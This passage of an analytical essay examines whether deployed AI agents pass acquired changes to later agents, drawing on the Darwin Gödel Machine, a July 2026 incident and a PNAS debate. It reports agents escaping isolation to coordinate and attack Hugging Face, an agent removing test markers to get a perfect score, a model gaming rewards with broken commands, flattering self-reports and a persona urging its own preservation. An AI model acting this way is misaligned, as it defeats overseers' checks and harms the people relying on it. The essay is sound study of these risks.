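The number of agents carrying a phrase can also grow while their share of all agents shrinks. If each agent starts ten sub-agents and the copying probability is 0.3, the expected number of carriers grows from 3 to 9 to 27 over three generations. But the third generation has 1,000 agents, so only 2.7% of them are expected to have the phrase. For the phrase to keep a steady share, carriers must start enough extra sub-agents to make up for the failed copies. If the copying probability is 0.9, other agents start three sub-agents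 each and carriers start four, the phrase settles at 60% of all agents. If the probability is 0.3, carriers would have to start at least eleven each for the phrase to keep a steady share.

A real chain of agents ends when the last agent finishes the task. The phrase is then lost, even if every agent copied it faithfully, unless one of them wrote it into a memory, a piece of code or some other record that later agents start from.

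### Descent with altered code in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Code can outlast a task more easily than an instruction can. The clearest example of such a lineage began with computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will be an improvement. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

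Their system started with one programming agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then went through 80 rounds, each of which produced a new agent:

1. A program chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent studied the records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code. The result was the child.
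3. The program tested the child on programming tasks.
4. If the child's code ran and it could still edit code, it joined the archive. Otherwise the program discarded it, since it could not have produced offspring.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its test score and fell with the number of working children it already had. An agent with a middling score and no children could therefore be more likely to be chosen than the top scorer, and every agent in the archive always kept some chance. The language model's weights stayed frozen, so only the code evolved.

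Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on two sets of tests. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing Python software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run. When the team tested the starting agent and the best one on all of Polyglot, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The best of many agents on a small sample usually scores well partly by luck, so the smaller gain is more trustworthy. The strongest SWE-bench agents were tested on 200 tasks, so luck matters less there.

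Two comparison runs suggest that descent itself contributed to the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in the children never improved the editing, and progress soon slowed. The other kept no archive and built each new agent from the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent, so keeping only the top scorer would have eliminated that line.

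The improvements included finer control over which lines of a file to view or replace, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. They also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the run had not used, the score rose from 19.0% with the original code to 59.5% with the evolved code. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The acquired traits were therefore in the code and could move to a different set of weights, though how much they helped depended on the model.

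This is descent with modification, and it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. It also has little division between worker and germ line. Zhang and colleagues chose programming as the task because editing one's own code is programming, so an agent that gets better at its work should also get better at producing offspring. People still chose the tests that defined success and wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could change neither. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, therefore compares the system to corn breeding, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry dispute that reading.

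Other systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants), so an agent with poor scores could still be valuable as an ancestor. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works. This is closer to a change within one life than to having offspring. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

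Agents could also decide how many variants of themselves to produce. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that make this choice by weighing the gain from a wider search against the resources it uses. In the model, generating more variants is worthwhile when each one takes few resources or when the agent learns poorly from experience. Such an agent would control part of the last column in the table of four acts, even if people still set the test.

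### What spread among 1,200 agents in July 2026

Agents can also inherit from agents that did not start them. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of these then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the messages and the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

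Habits could spread through the board without any agent launching another. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the clutter on the board and set up a mailbox too, apparently without knowing of the first. About eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes a different agent had looked at it and copied the idea. Wijk and colleagues regard this as the earliest clear case of copying they found. They counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

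The separate inventions affect how to interpret the other cases, because a shared model could explain a shared habit without any imitation, as with the chatbot personas. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. The copied mailbox is stronger evidence of imitation because the agent mentioned in its reasoning the convention it was adopting.

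The agent that had founded the main board also gained something like an heir. It met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and sent the newcomer a file of findings and unfinished projects. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor. While active, the newcomer sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. The newcomer inherited the founder's work, but the founder had not reproduced, because OpenAI had launched both agents.

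*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that a self-description spread through the board, much as the phrase spread through the chain of sub-agents. Some agents called the group a "swarm", and reading the word may have led others to see themselves as members, cooperate more and write more such messages. The essay bases this hypothesis on a few published fragments and suggests checking whether the language became more collective over time. A reader's comment proposes instead that agents helped others in the hope of getting help back. Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades and several cases in which agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. This is evidence against pure exchange, but it does not show that the word "swarm" had any effect.

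Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but some of what they had written remained on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first group's practice of signing messages to prove who had written them. The researchers did not investigate this further because it fell outside the dates they had agreed to study, but it is the best evidence in their report that a habit acquired during one run reached agents in another.

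OpenAI says that it wiped an earlier board on 6 July, but the behaviour returned. A new set of agents began running on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some of them had started exchanging messages. They could not have read the old board, so they either came up with the idea afresh or had a tendency towards it from training. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. The investigation did not cover how the tendency arose.

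The report doesn't show that anything the agents did in July changed a model's weights. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and barred its researchers from using it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether that model might have influenced other models indirectly, for example by producing text that a later model trains on.

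## Whether deployed instances are still sterile

Some of what OpenAI's agents wrote in July 2026 reached agents that started later, although nothing shows that it changed any model's weights. The case for concern about inheritance of this kind has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An instance is sterile only if the changes that arise in it reach no later agent.
2. Persistent memory, write-back and the launching of sub-agents let some of those changes through.
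3. Some of the changes that get through affect how often people or agents pass them on.
4. Selection therefore acts on variants that arise while AI systems are in use.

The first two premises support a weak conclusion, that some deployed instances are no longer sterile. Even all four premises together don't support the stronger conclusion that many people who worry about AI evolution have in mind, that selection will build agents that serve themselves at people's expense. Selection can instead make an organism depend on people, as it did with maize, which can hardly scatter its own seeds after thousands of years of selection by farmers.

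### From inheritance to selection

Deployed instances pass changes on to later instances in some systems but not in others. A company does this when it copies an assistant's notes into new assistants, and Cursor does it when it trains its programming model on users' reactions. Launching sub-agents passes on much less by itself, because their instructions disappear when the task ends unless an agent stores them.

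Selection also requires that a change spreads because of what it does, and inheritance alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a company runs 100 assistants, ten of which have picked up the same note. Every month it replaces them all, and each new assistant starts with a copy of some current assistant's memory. If the company picks memories at random, the expected number of assistants with the note stays at ten. If it is 20% more likely to pick an assistant that has the note, the share *p* that have it becomes, on average,

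1.2*p* / (1 + 0.2*p*)

in the following month. After ten months the note is in about 41% of the assistants. If one copy in ten loses the note, because a summary leaves it out, the share reaches only 17% by then and eventually levels off at 40%.

The arithmetic is the same whether the note improves the assistants' work or only makes them describe it more favourably, as long as the company's choice depends on something the note affects.

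There is a little direct evidence that changes spread in this way. Mailboxes spread among the agents that shared a message board in July, probably because the mailboxes helped with the clutter there. Cursor's model came to issue broken commands because doing so avoided negative rewards. Both variants became common because of their effects, but neither case shows selection lasting long enough to build anything complicated.

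### The Pando problem

One could also object that an instance is the wrong thing to call sterile. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks on one root system, and, as with any aspen clone, biologists can count it as one individual or many. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls the corresponding difficulty with AI systems the Pando problem. A person who talks to a chatbot could be dealing with one chat, with a persona (a character that the model produces in many chats), with the model, or with a family of related models. The answer to the sterility question changes with the choice:

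| If the individual is | A change acquired in use is | Can later individuals inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chat | Anything that entered its context | Only if someone or something stores it |
| A persona | A shift in the character | Yes, through saved conversations, possibly on another model |
| A model | A change to its weights or to a memory that all its instances share | Yes, if the developer builds the next model from it |
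| A model family | The replacement of one model by another | The question hardly applies, because the family is itself a lineage |

The persona is the least familiar of these. In a short story that Kulveit had ChatGPT write, a chatbot character tells a user that its identity is in their conversations rather than the company's weights. It asks the user to save the conversations and fine-tune a freely available model on them. The story was written on request, so it is poor evidence of what a chatbot would do unprompted. But users can already take the steps it describes, and a persona that moved this way would have left its original weights behind.

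If the model is the individual, write-back looks like learning rather than inheritance. A child who burns a hand and then avoids stoves has passed nothing on to the next generation. By the same reasoning, an update that changes how all of a model's instances behave would only be something the model learned.

This objection changes the description but does not refute the first premise. Whether a mutation in one of Pando's trunks gets into the roots that send up new trunks does not depend on whether a botanist counts the grove as one tree or many. Likewise, whether a note alters what later instances start from does not depend on how we count the instances.

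The choice of unit matters more for selection, which needs a population whose members differ. If fifty agents all read the same memory, they have no inherited differences for selection to act on. The notes in that memory do differ, and if agents reuse some more than others, selection could act on the notes. A note that spreads well might make agents more careful, more talkative or worse at their work, but it need not make them look after themselves.

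It is also unclear whose interests a "self-serving" agent would serve. Kulveit warns that people who imagine a human-like individual may expect more stable goals than a chat has, and may overlook cooperation between instances that share a model. He compares setting two such instances against each other to fencing with a toothpick in each hand, which is hard to turn into a real fight because the person knows both hands' moves.

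### Domestication

Boudry and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue in *The Selfish Machine* that we can't infer anything about selfishness from this. They mainly criticise Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argues that competition between companies and between countries will favour deceptive, power-seeking AI agents.

Boudry and Friederich think that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's sense includes dog breeding. But the evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. A wild animal that looks after itself usually leaves more young, whereas a dog that attacks people often leaves none, because people kill it or stop it from breeding. Dog breeding has therefore produced many meek and obedient animals.

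A population is usually considered domesticated if people decide which of its members reproduce, and it becomes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, according to Boudry and Friederich, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. For example, people developed GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and copying itself with slight changes.

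A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to be vicious. Competition between developers does not necessarily make their products more dangerous. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators require it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little about how it works. They reply that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about genes and occasionally produced poisonous potatoes, but that this ignorance did not make selection blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

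None of this requires instances to be sterile. A dog can pass new germ-line mutations to her puppies and still be domesticated. Losing sterility even helps Boudry and Friederich's case in one respect, because they treat a clear division between germ line and soma as one mark of a typical Darwinian process, and free sharing between lineages as a departure from it. Agents that pick up one another's notes and adapters lack that division and share between lineages. This helps the case only a little, though, because plants and corals evolve without setting aside a germ line early.

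A larger gap in the argument is that a developer may choose the checkpoint while software and agents determine which notes get written, retrieved and copied, much as a kennel owner decides which dogs mate but not which fleas breed on them. Selection among notes could be blind even if selection among models is not. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about human culture. When people copy songs, rituals or beliefs without much thought, the ones that spread can harm the people who copy them, as addictions and superstitions do. They say this happens less when people deliberately steer a tradition.

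Deception could also undermine domestication. An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument set out to explain. For selection to explain that selfishness, deception would have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Frequent write-back shortens the time this would take, since a developer that produced a new checkpoint every five hours would go through about 1,750 in a year. Whether developers would notice the deception depends on how well they test each version.

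### What training selects

Another objection concerns what selection acts on. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) starts from the fact that every ancestor of every animal alive today survived long enough to reproduce. An animal that dies before reproducing passes on nothing, so self-preservation came first, and every other ability evolved to serve it.

Unlike natural selection, training favours weights that reduce errors on a task, network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful models and data that leads to the desired behaviour. An intermediate version of the weights can perform badly and still contribute, because the next adjustment starts from it. Training doesn't normally measure whether the system survives. Drexler concludes that training doesn't by default give AI systems a basic drive to survive. A species has to reproduce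 and exist continuously to persist, but an AI system doesn't, because people can build, copy and start it when they need it.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals or act to preserve themselves. They may learn this behaviour by imitating the people who wrote their training data, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. Developers may also design systems that maintain goals over long periods. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that people could make differently. He worries more about systems that become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media feeds already do.

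Drexler's argument, like the argument from domestication, does not depend on instances being sterile. He explicitly accepts "fleet learning", in which many instances share weight updates based on what all of them have encountered. Knowledge and habits then carry over from one version to the next, but in his view no individual has to survive for this to happen.

People also choose among whole AI systems, which weakens the contrast with animals. Drexler himself says that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and he compares this to breeding domestic animals. A checkpoint that users dislike may have no descendants. The main difference from evolution in the wild is that people select for usefulness.

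Training is also no longer the only process that shapes what an agent does. If agents keep copying one note and ignore another, the first persists and the second may vanish, whatever training measured. This puts survival pressure on the text without giving the agent that reads it any drive to survive, but Drexler's account of training doesn't rule out notes that spread while harming users. Drexler says he needs to show only that some designs keep capable systems under control, not that all do. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger is inevitable, but it leaves open whether the memory systems developers actually build are among the safe designs.

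### The exchange in *PNAS*

These disagreements appeared in *PNAS* in 2026. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, an experiment with digital organisms that Boudry describes in his response, shows what can happen in an ecosystem scenario. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites, and others into parasites of those parasites.

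Müller and colleagues think that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring, for three reasons quoted by Boudry. Farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect their control over the animal, while developers select for cognitive ability, which does affect control. Control is also spread among many people, since anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Finally, selection happens at several stages, so a company may select for obedience and a platform that uses its model may then select for whatever keeps people watching.

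A lineage of models can evolve even if every running instance is sterile, because a hobbyist can fine-tune a public model and others can build on the result. Write-back would only speed this up. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that the researchers want "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

Boudry answered in an essay, followed by a magazine version, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (19 May 2026), and then a condensed commentary in *PNAS*. He argues that selection by many separate people is still selective breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central plan, and their different tastes pulled the crops in different directions. A wide range of users should likewise make it less likely that AI systems all evolve towards one selfish type. Boudry compares AI systems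 selected for addictiveness or for use in attacks to cigarettes, which do harm because of what their makers want. He also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves. The point about breeders is better, but Darwin's account of breeding makes it less reassuring. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a plan, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals they like best. Users who keep whichever assistant flatters them are selecting for flattery, even if they don't mean to. They may not want the result, even though their selection is not blind in Boudry's sense. The commentary's case, like that of the earlier paper with Friederich, depends on who selects and would hold even if no instance were sterile.

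Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people won't understand their inner workings and will have to judge them by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, while a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about ten. Breeders face this problem too, and it applies equally to sterile and fertile instances.

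The reply also argues that a deceptive agent could gain influence over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. It cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. This part of the argument does require a loss of sterility, at least among the copies, because exact copies can spread without evolving. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce the copying seen so far, but they present it as a step that makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

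Responding to the reply in *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will judge AI systems by their behaviour, and notes that breeders have always judged dogs that way. But he rejects the claim that AI systems deceive people for their own ends. In biology, deception serves an interest. A moth with deceptive markings does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for those markings become more or less common depending on how well the markings work. Boudry says a deployed language model has no comparable stake, because "nothing about its future propagation depends" on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes Drexler in support.

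This step does assume that deployed instances are sterile, which is false for some systems already in use. When a developer trains the next version on users' reactions, an answer that wins approval by misleading the user can make similar answers more common. Cursor's model learned to issue broken commands through this kind of loop. Stored memory can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, as when the simulated service agent gave out refunds because an earlier refund had earned it a high rating.

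Boudry also says that a real interest requires some "cohesive agent" whose survival is at stake, so he might reply that no such agent survives or dies in these cases. But he grants interests to genes, which are not cohesive agents either, because their effects influence how common they become. By that standard, a stored note or a trained habit could also have interests. Domestication would give him a stronger reply. Cursor sets its own rewards and checks each version before release, so it can select against a habit it notices. This reply is weaker for a shared memory that nobody reads.

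The two sides also differ over how much caution is justified. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and gives the example of countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots. Even so, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous, and they disagree mainly about how close it is.

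### Verdicts for four kinds of agent

"AI" is too broad a category for a single answer. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that *PNAS* published a week after the reply, propose assessing each system separately. They would check whether it can start new instances, whether its memories, adapters, tools or code persist and pass to later agents, whether anything alters them, whether anything favours some versions over others, and whether it can act on outside systems. The middle three correspond roughly to heredity, variation and selection. Applied to four common arrangements, they give different results:

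| Kind of agent | Is it sterile? | What could selection act on? | Who or what does the selecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stateless chat | Yes, unless someone stores or trains on its output | Nothing that arises in the chat | Nobody |
| An agent with a private memory | Yes, as long as nobody copies the memory | Notes within that memory | The agent and its retrieval software |
| Agents that share a skill library | No | Skills in the library | Agents, retrieval software and any reviewers |
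| An agent whose adapter users copy | No | Adapters | Users, and the sites that recommend adapters |

A stateless chat starts from the checkpoint and leaves nothing behind, so Boudry's claim that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone holds here. It no longer holds if the provider trains a later model on the conversation, and a user may not be able to tell whether this happens.

An agent with a private memory can change a great deal while deployed. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during one continuous run. Notes the agent retrieves often may crowd out the others, somewhat as a fast-growing cell line spreads through a body. This can unintentionally make the agent less safe. But the process stays inside one agent and ends when someone deletes the memory, so there is little opportunity for complex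 traits to develop.

The case for selection on changes acquired in use is strongest for a shared skill library. One agent writes a skill, others use or revise it, and the versions that agents retrieve most often are most likely to shape later ones. This is breeding if people review each skill before it enters the library, but without that review only the underlying model is domesticated. Selection would then favour skills that are often retrieved and rewritten, whether or not they are useful. Even then, the strong conclusion doesn't follow for the agents, because they all draw on the same library and so have few inherited differences. Repeated rewriting also tends to corrupt stored lessons, and a skill that loses its content within a few revisions cannot accumulate improvements, whether they make it more useful or only more likely to be retrieved.

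Users can copy an adapter much as gardeners propagate a plant by cuttings. They can fine-tune the copies further, and popular adapters leave more descendants. The copies inherit the adapter's traits even though people do the copying. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside structures and cultural practices can supply the heritable differences in success on which selection acts, and that an AI device needs only to have its algorithms copied to reproduce. Selection on adapters therefore seems likely wherever enough people share them. It will favour whatever makes people choose an adapter and pass it on, which could be accuracy, flattery or compliance with requests that other models refuse. This is domestication by many breeders, some of whom want traits that harm other people. An adapter would become feral only if agents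 began copying and altering it without anyone deciding that they should.

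## What selection would favour among agents that pass on acquired changes

Evolutionary theory makes predictions about which variants will become common when agents share skills or users copy adapters. Some of these predictions are unwelcome, but each depends on conditions that a given AI system may not meet.

### Copying success and good work

Selection favours variants that leave more copies, whether or not they do their job well. A fast-growing stem-cell line can supply more than its share of a body's eggs and sperm while harming that body. Similarly, agents that work badly can spread if the person or program choosing which to copy judges them by anything other than the quality of their work.

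Suppose a company runs a very large number of assistants, and one in 1,000 has saved a note telling it to end every report by stressing how well the task went. The note makes the reports slightly worse, because the assistant plays down problems, but managers enjoy reading them. In each cycle the company replaces all its assistants with copies of current ones, and an assistant with the note leaves 10% more copies than one without it. After *t* cycles, the share of assistants with the note is

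0.001 × 1.1ᵗ / (0.999 + 0.001 × 1.1ᵗ)

The company could respond by checking quality, which might cut the note's advantage to 4.5%. Or it could delete every assistant's memory every 20 cycles. After each deletion, the note would arise again in one assistant in 1,000.

| Cycle | Share with a 10% advantage | Share if checks cut the advantage to 4.5% | Share with a 10% advantage and regular resets |
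|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7%, just before a reset |
| 50 | 10.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 93% | 7.6% | 0.7%, just before a reset |

Without checks or resets, the note is still rare enough after 20 cycles to escape notice, but more than half the assistants carry it by cycle 73. Quality checks make a large difference by cycle 100 because small differences in growth compound, but they only delay the spread, and the note still reaches half the assistants after about 157 cycles. Resets keep it below about 0.7% of assistants indefinitely, even if nobody knows that the note is harmful, but they also remove useful notes.

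These figures assume that chance hardly matters, that every copy keeps the note, and that its advantage never changes. If the company has only 1,000 assistants, just one has the note at first. In a standard model in which the number of copies varies randomly around its average, the note has an 82% chance of dying out despite its advantage. It also declines if more than one copy in eleven loses it, for example because a summary leaves it out. Its advantage may also shrink as it spreads, because managers may be less impressed once most reports end the same way.

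A reset works only if it covers everything that later assistants start from and the note is slow to return. After OpenAI wiped its agents' message board on 6 July 2026, new agents were exchanging messages again within two days. If the company's note reappeared in one assistant in 20 after each reset, it would spread to about 26% of assistants before the next reset.

A successful variant may never reach every agent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who run AI assistants with minimal supervision. Less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones, while random changes keep adding variety. The population keeps fluctuating around a favoured range of strategies instead of settling on one type.

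There is some evidence that AI variants can succeed by scoring well instead of working well. Cursor's model, which learned to issue broken commands, is one case. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes another from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system in which programming agents rewrite their own code. A test checked for agents that falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant removed the markers that the test used to detect such claims. It got a perfect score without fixing the underlying problem, so selection on that score would have favoured it.

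### Harmful changes that nothing removes

Most mutations that affect an organism's reproduction reduce it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) explains that mutation alone would therefore lower a population's average fitness, or rate of reproduction, but selection raises it, and the population settles where the two effects balance.

Agents that repeatedly rewrite their memories could face the same problem. Suppose each cycle of rewriting introduces a serious fault into 2% of fault-free memories. If nothing removes faulty memories, 87% contain at least one fault after 100 cycles. If the company copies agents with faulty memories 10% less often, and further faults make no difference, the faulty share settles at 20% (2% divided by 10%). But if the company copies them only 1% less often, selection removes faults more slowly than rewriting adds them, and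 eventually every memory is faulty.

The clearest evidence is the experiment in which GPT-5.4 kept updating its lessons and got worse at puzzles it could already solve. Nothing in that procedure removed bad lessons, whereas agents that store only results checked against the correct answer can improve.

Selection can remove some faults while traits that nobody measures get worse. In the misevolution experiments, agents' memories of ordinary work made them more likely to carry out harmful requests. A company that copied the agents with the best results on ordinary work would have had no reason to notice the change.

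When changes are frequent and mostly harmful, selection can also favour robust variants over the best ones. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", after the picture of fitness as a landscape with peaks. Offspring of a type on a tall, narrow peak easily fall off it, while those on a low, broad peak mostly stay on it. In a version of Harris's model with two traits that can mutate, a population on a peak grows at the following fraction of its fittest type's rate:

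2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*))

Here *ν* is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. If the typical mutation is as large as the peak is wide, the fraction is 38%. If the peak is ten times that wide, the fraction is 90%, so a broad peak can win even if it is less than half as high as a narrow one. Harris cites experiments on viruses that support the prediction.

For agents, this suggests that careless rewriting would favour lessons that still work after a bad paraphrase, such as "run the tests before you finish", while a more valuable lesson that depends on an exact list of exceptions might disappear. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about agents, and it doesn't apply where software copies notes word for word.

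### How much faster acquired changes can spread

If agents inherit only the weights, a useful discovery can't spread until the next checkpoint, and even Cursor's unusually fast cycle takes five hours. By contrast, on the message board in July 2026, one agent copied another's idea for a mailbox within about seven minutes after it appeared.

Bacteria provide a biological precedent because they can take up useful genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Stuff reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest a language model could go further by predicting which function it needs to replicate and survive, then finding and adding code that provides it.

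In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT estimate how much inherited learning could speed up adaptation. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chooses it and the other fails. Individuals that choose the successful action leave offspring, and the rest leave none. A lineage whose members always choose the same action eventually dies out, because that action will fail in some generation. If one action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when its members choose that action with probability *p* too.

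Let *f* be the probability with which a lineage's members actually choose it. The growth that the lineage loses per generation, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, and for small gaps between *f* and *p*, doubling the gap roughly quadruples the regret.

The environment then changes. An action that used to succeed 40% of the time now succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, while the rest still choose the action 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

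- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the common one.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the common lineage also learns. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, the common lineage also tries out variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an outside evaluator picks the best before the usual learning takes place.

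Over 200,000 simulated histories, the average number of generations needed to reduce the population's growth regret to a given fraction of its starting value was:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is delayed mostly because the better lineage starts out rare. Making that lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations, according to the model's formula. If no lineage has the new behaviour at the start, Darwinian adaptation never happens, because the model has no mutation. A lineage that learns can adapt without waiting for a rare competitor to replace it.

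The advantage of inherited learning disappears if learning is too slow. In this example, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap in each generation to beat selection in the long run. When Lo and Zhao reduced the share closed in each generation to 1%, Lamarckian evolution took 223 generations to reach the 1% mark, compared with 145 without learning. Slow learning improves the common lineage just enough to keep the better one from replacing it quickly. By analogy, agents that slowly improve a poor method could delay the spread of a better one.

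In the model, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each extra variant helps less if any one of them can close only part of the gap. An agent that did not economise would try as many as its resources allowed. Lo and Zhao compare this with OpenAI's simultaneous use of roughly 10,000 agents in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An agent that did economise would try fewer variants, especially on hard problems, where each attempt achieves less.

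The exact figures aren't forecasts for any real system. A generation in the model could be a five-hour training cycle or a single task. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant and every lesson is an improvement, but the experiments on rewritten memories show that real lessons can make an agent worse.

### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best probability is 60% but the evaluator rewards agents for approaching 50%. The agents move towards 50% as fast as they would towards a correct target, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Their measured performance keeps improving, but their true growth regret never falls to zero.

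In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the rare lineage that already chooses the action 60% of the time still leaves more offspring in the real environment and gradually takes over. But its advantage is smaller when the wrong target is closer to the right one. By the model's formulas, the lineage needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population if the others stay at 40%, and about 450 if they have moved to 50%. A nearly correct test can therefore leave an error in place for much longer than a bad one, although the error does less damage in each generation.

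AI developers can't count on selection to correct harmful acquired changes, because it can do so only if some agents have kept the right behaviour and real outcomes determine which agents leave copies. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same kind of test scores guided both improvement and the choice of parents, so selection couldn't independently correct a flaw in the tests. Lo and Zhao recommend evaluating systems independently of their own assessments and keeping the ability to reject unsafe changes. They also suggest limiting the scale of autonomous search when improvements arrive faster than people can check them.

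### Variants that move between lineages

If a variant passes only from an agent to copies of that agent, its future depends on whether people keep copying the agent. A variant that can also spread to agents in other lineages depends less on its host. Contagious cancers and the Cape honeybee similarly depend less on the bodies and colonies they damage.

Suppose a note makes agents less useful, so the company copies them 10% less often. With no other way to spread, the note disappears. Now let each agent that has the note also pass it to one unrelated agent with a probability of 15% in each cycle. While the note is rare, nearly every agent it reaches is new to it, so the number of carriers is multiplied in each cycle by

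0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035

In this simple model, the note therefore eventually spreads to every agent. Selection among the agents can then no longer act against it, because none is free of it. The probability of passing the note on has to exceed about 11% per cycle to make up for the harm.

A note that spreads sideways can also be useful. A useful note that raised copying by 10% and spread sideways at the same rate would grow much faster, by 26.5% per cycle. But sideways spread makes harm to the agent less of an obstacle, and selection can even favour a harmful feature if it also helps the note spread. A note with an instruction to copy it into every shared file might waste an agent's time and still reach more agents than a useful tip would.

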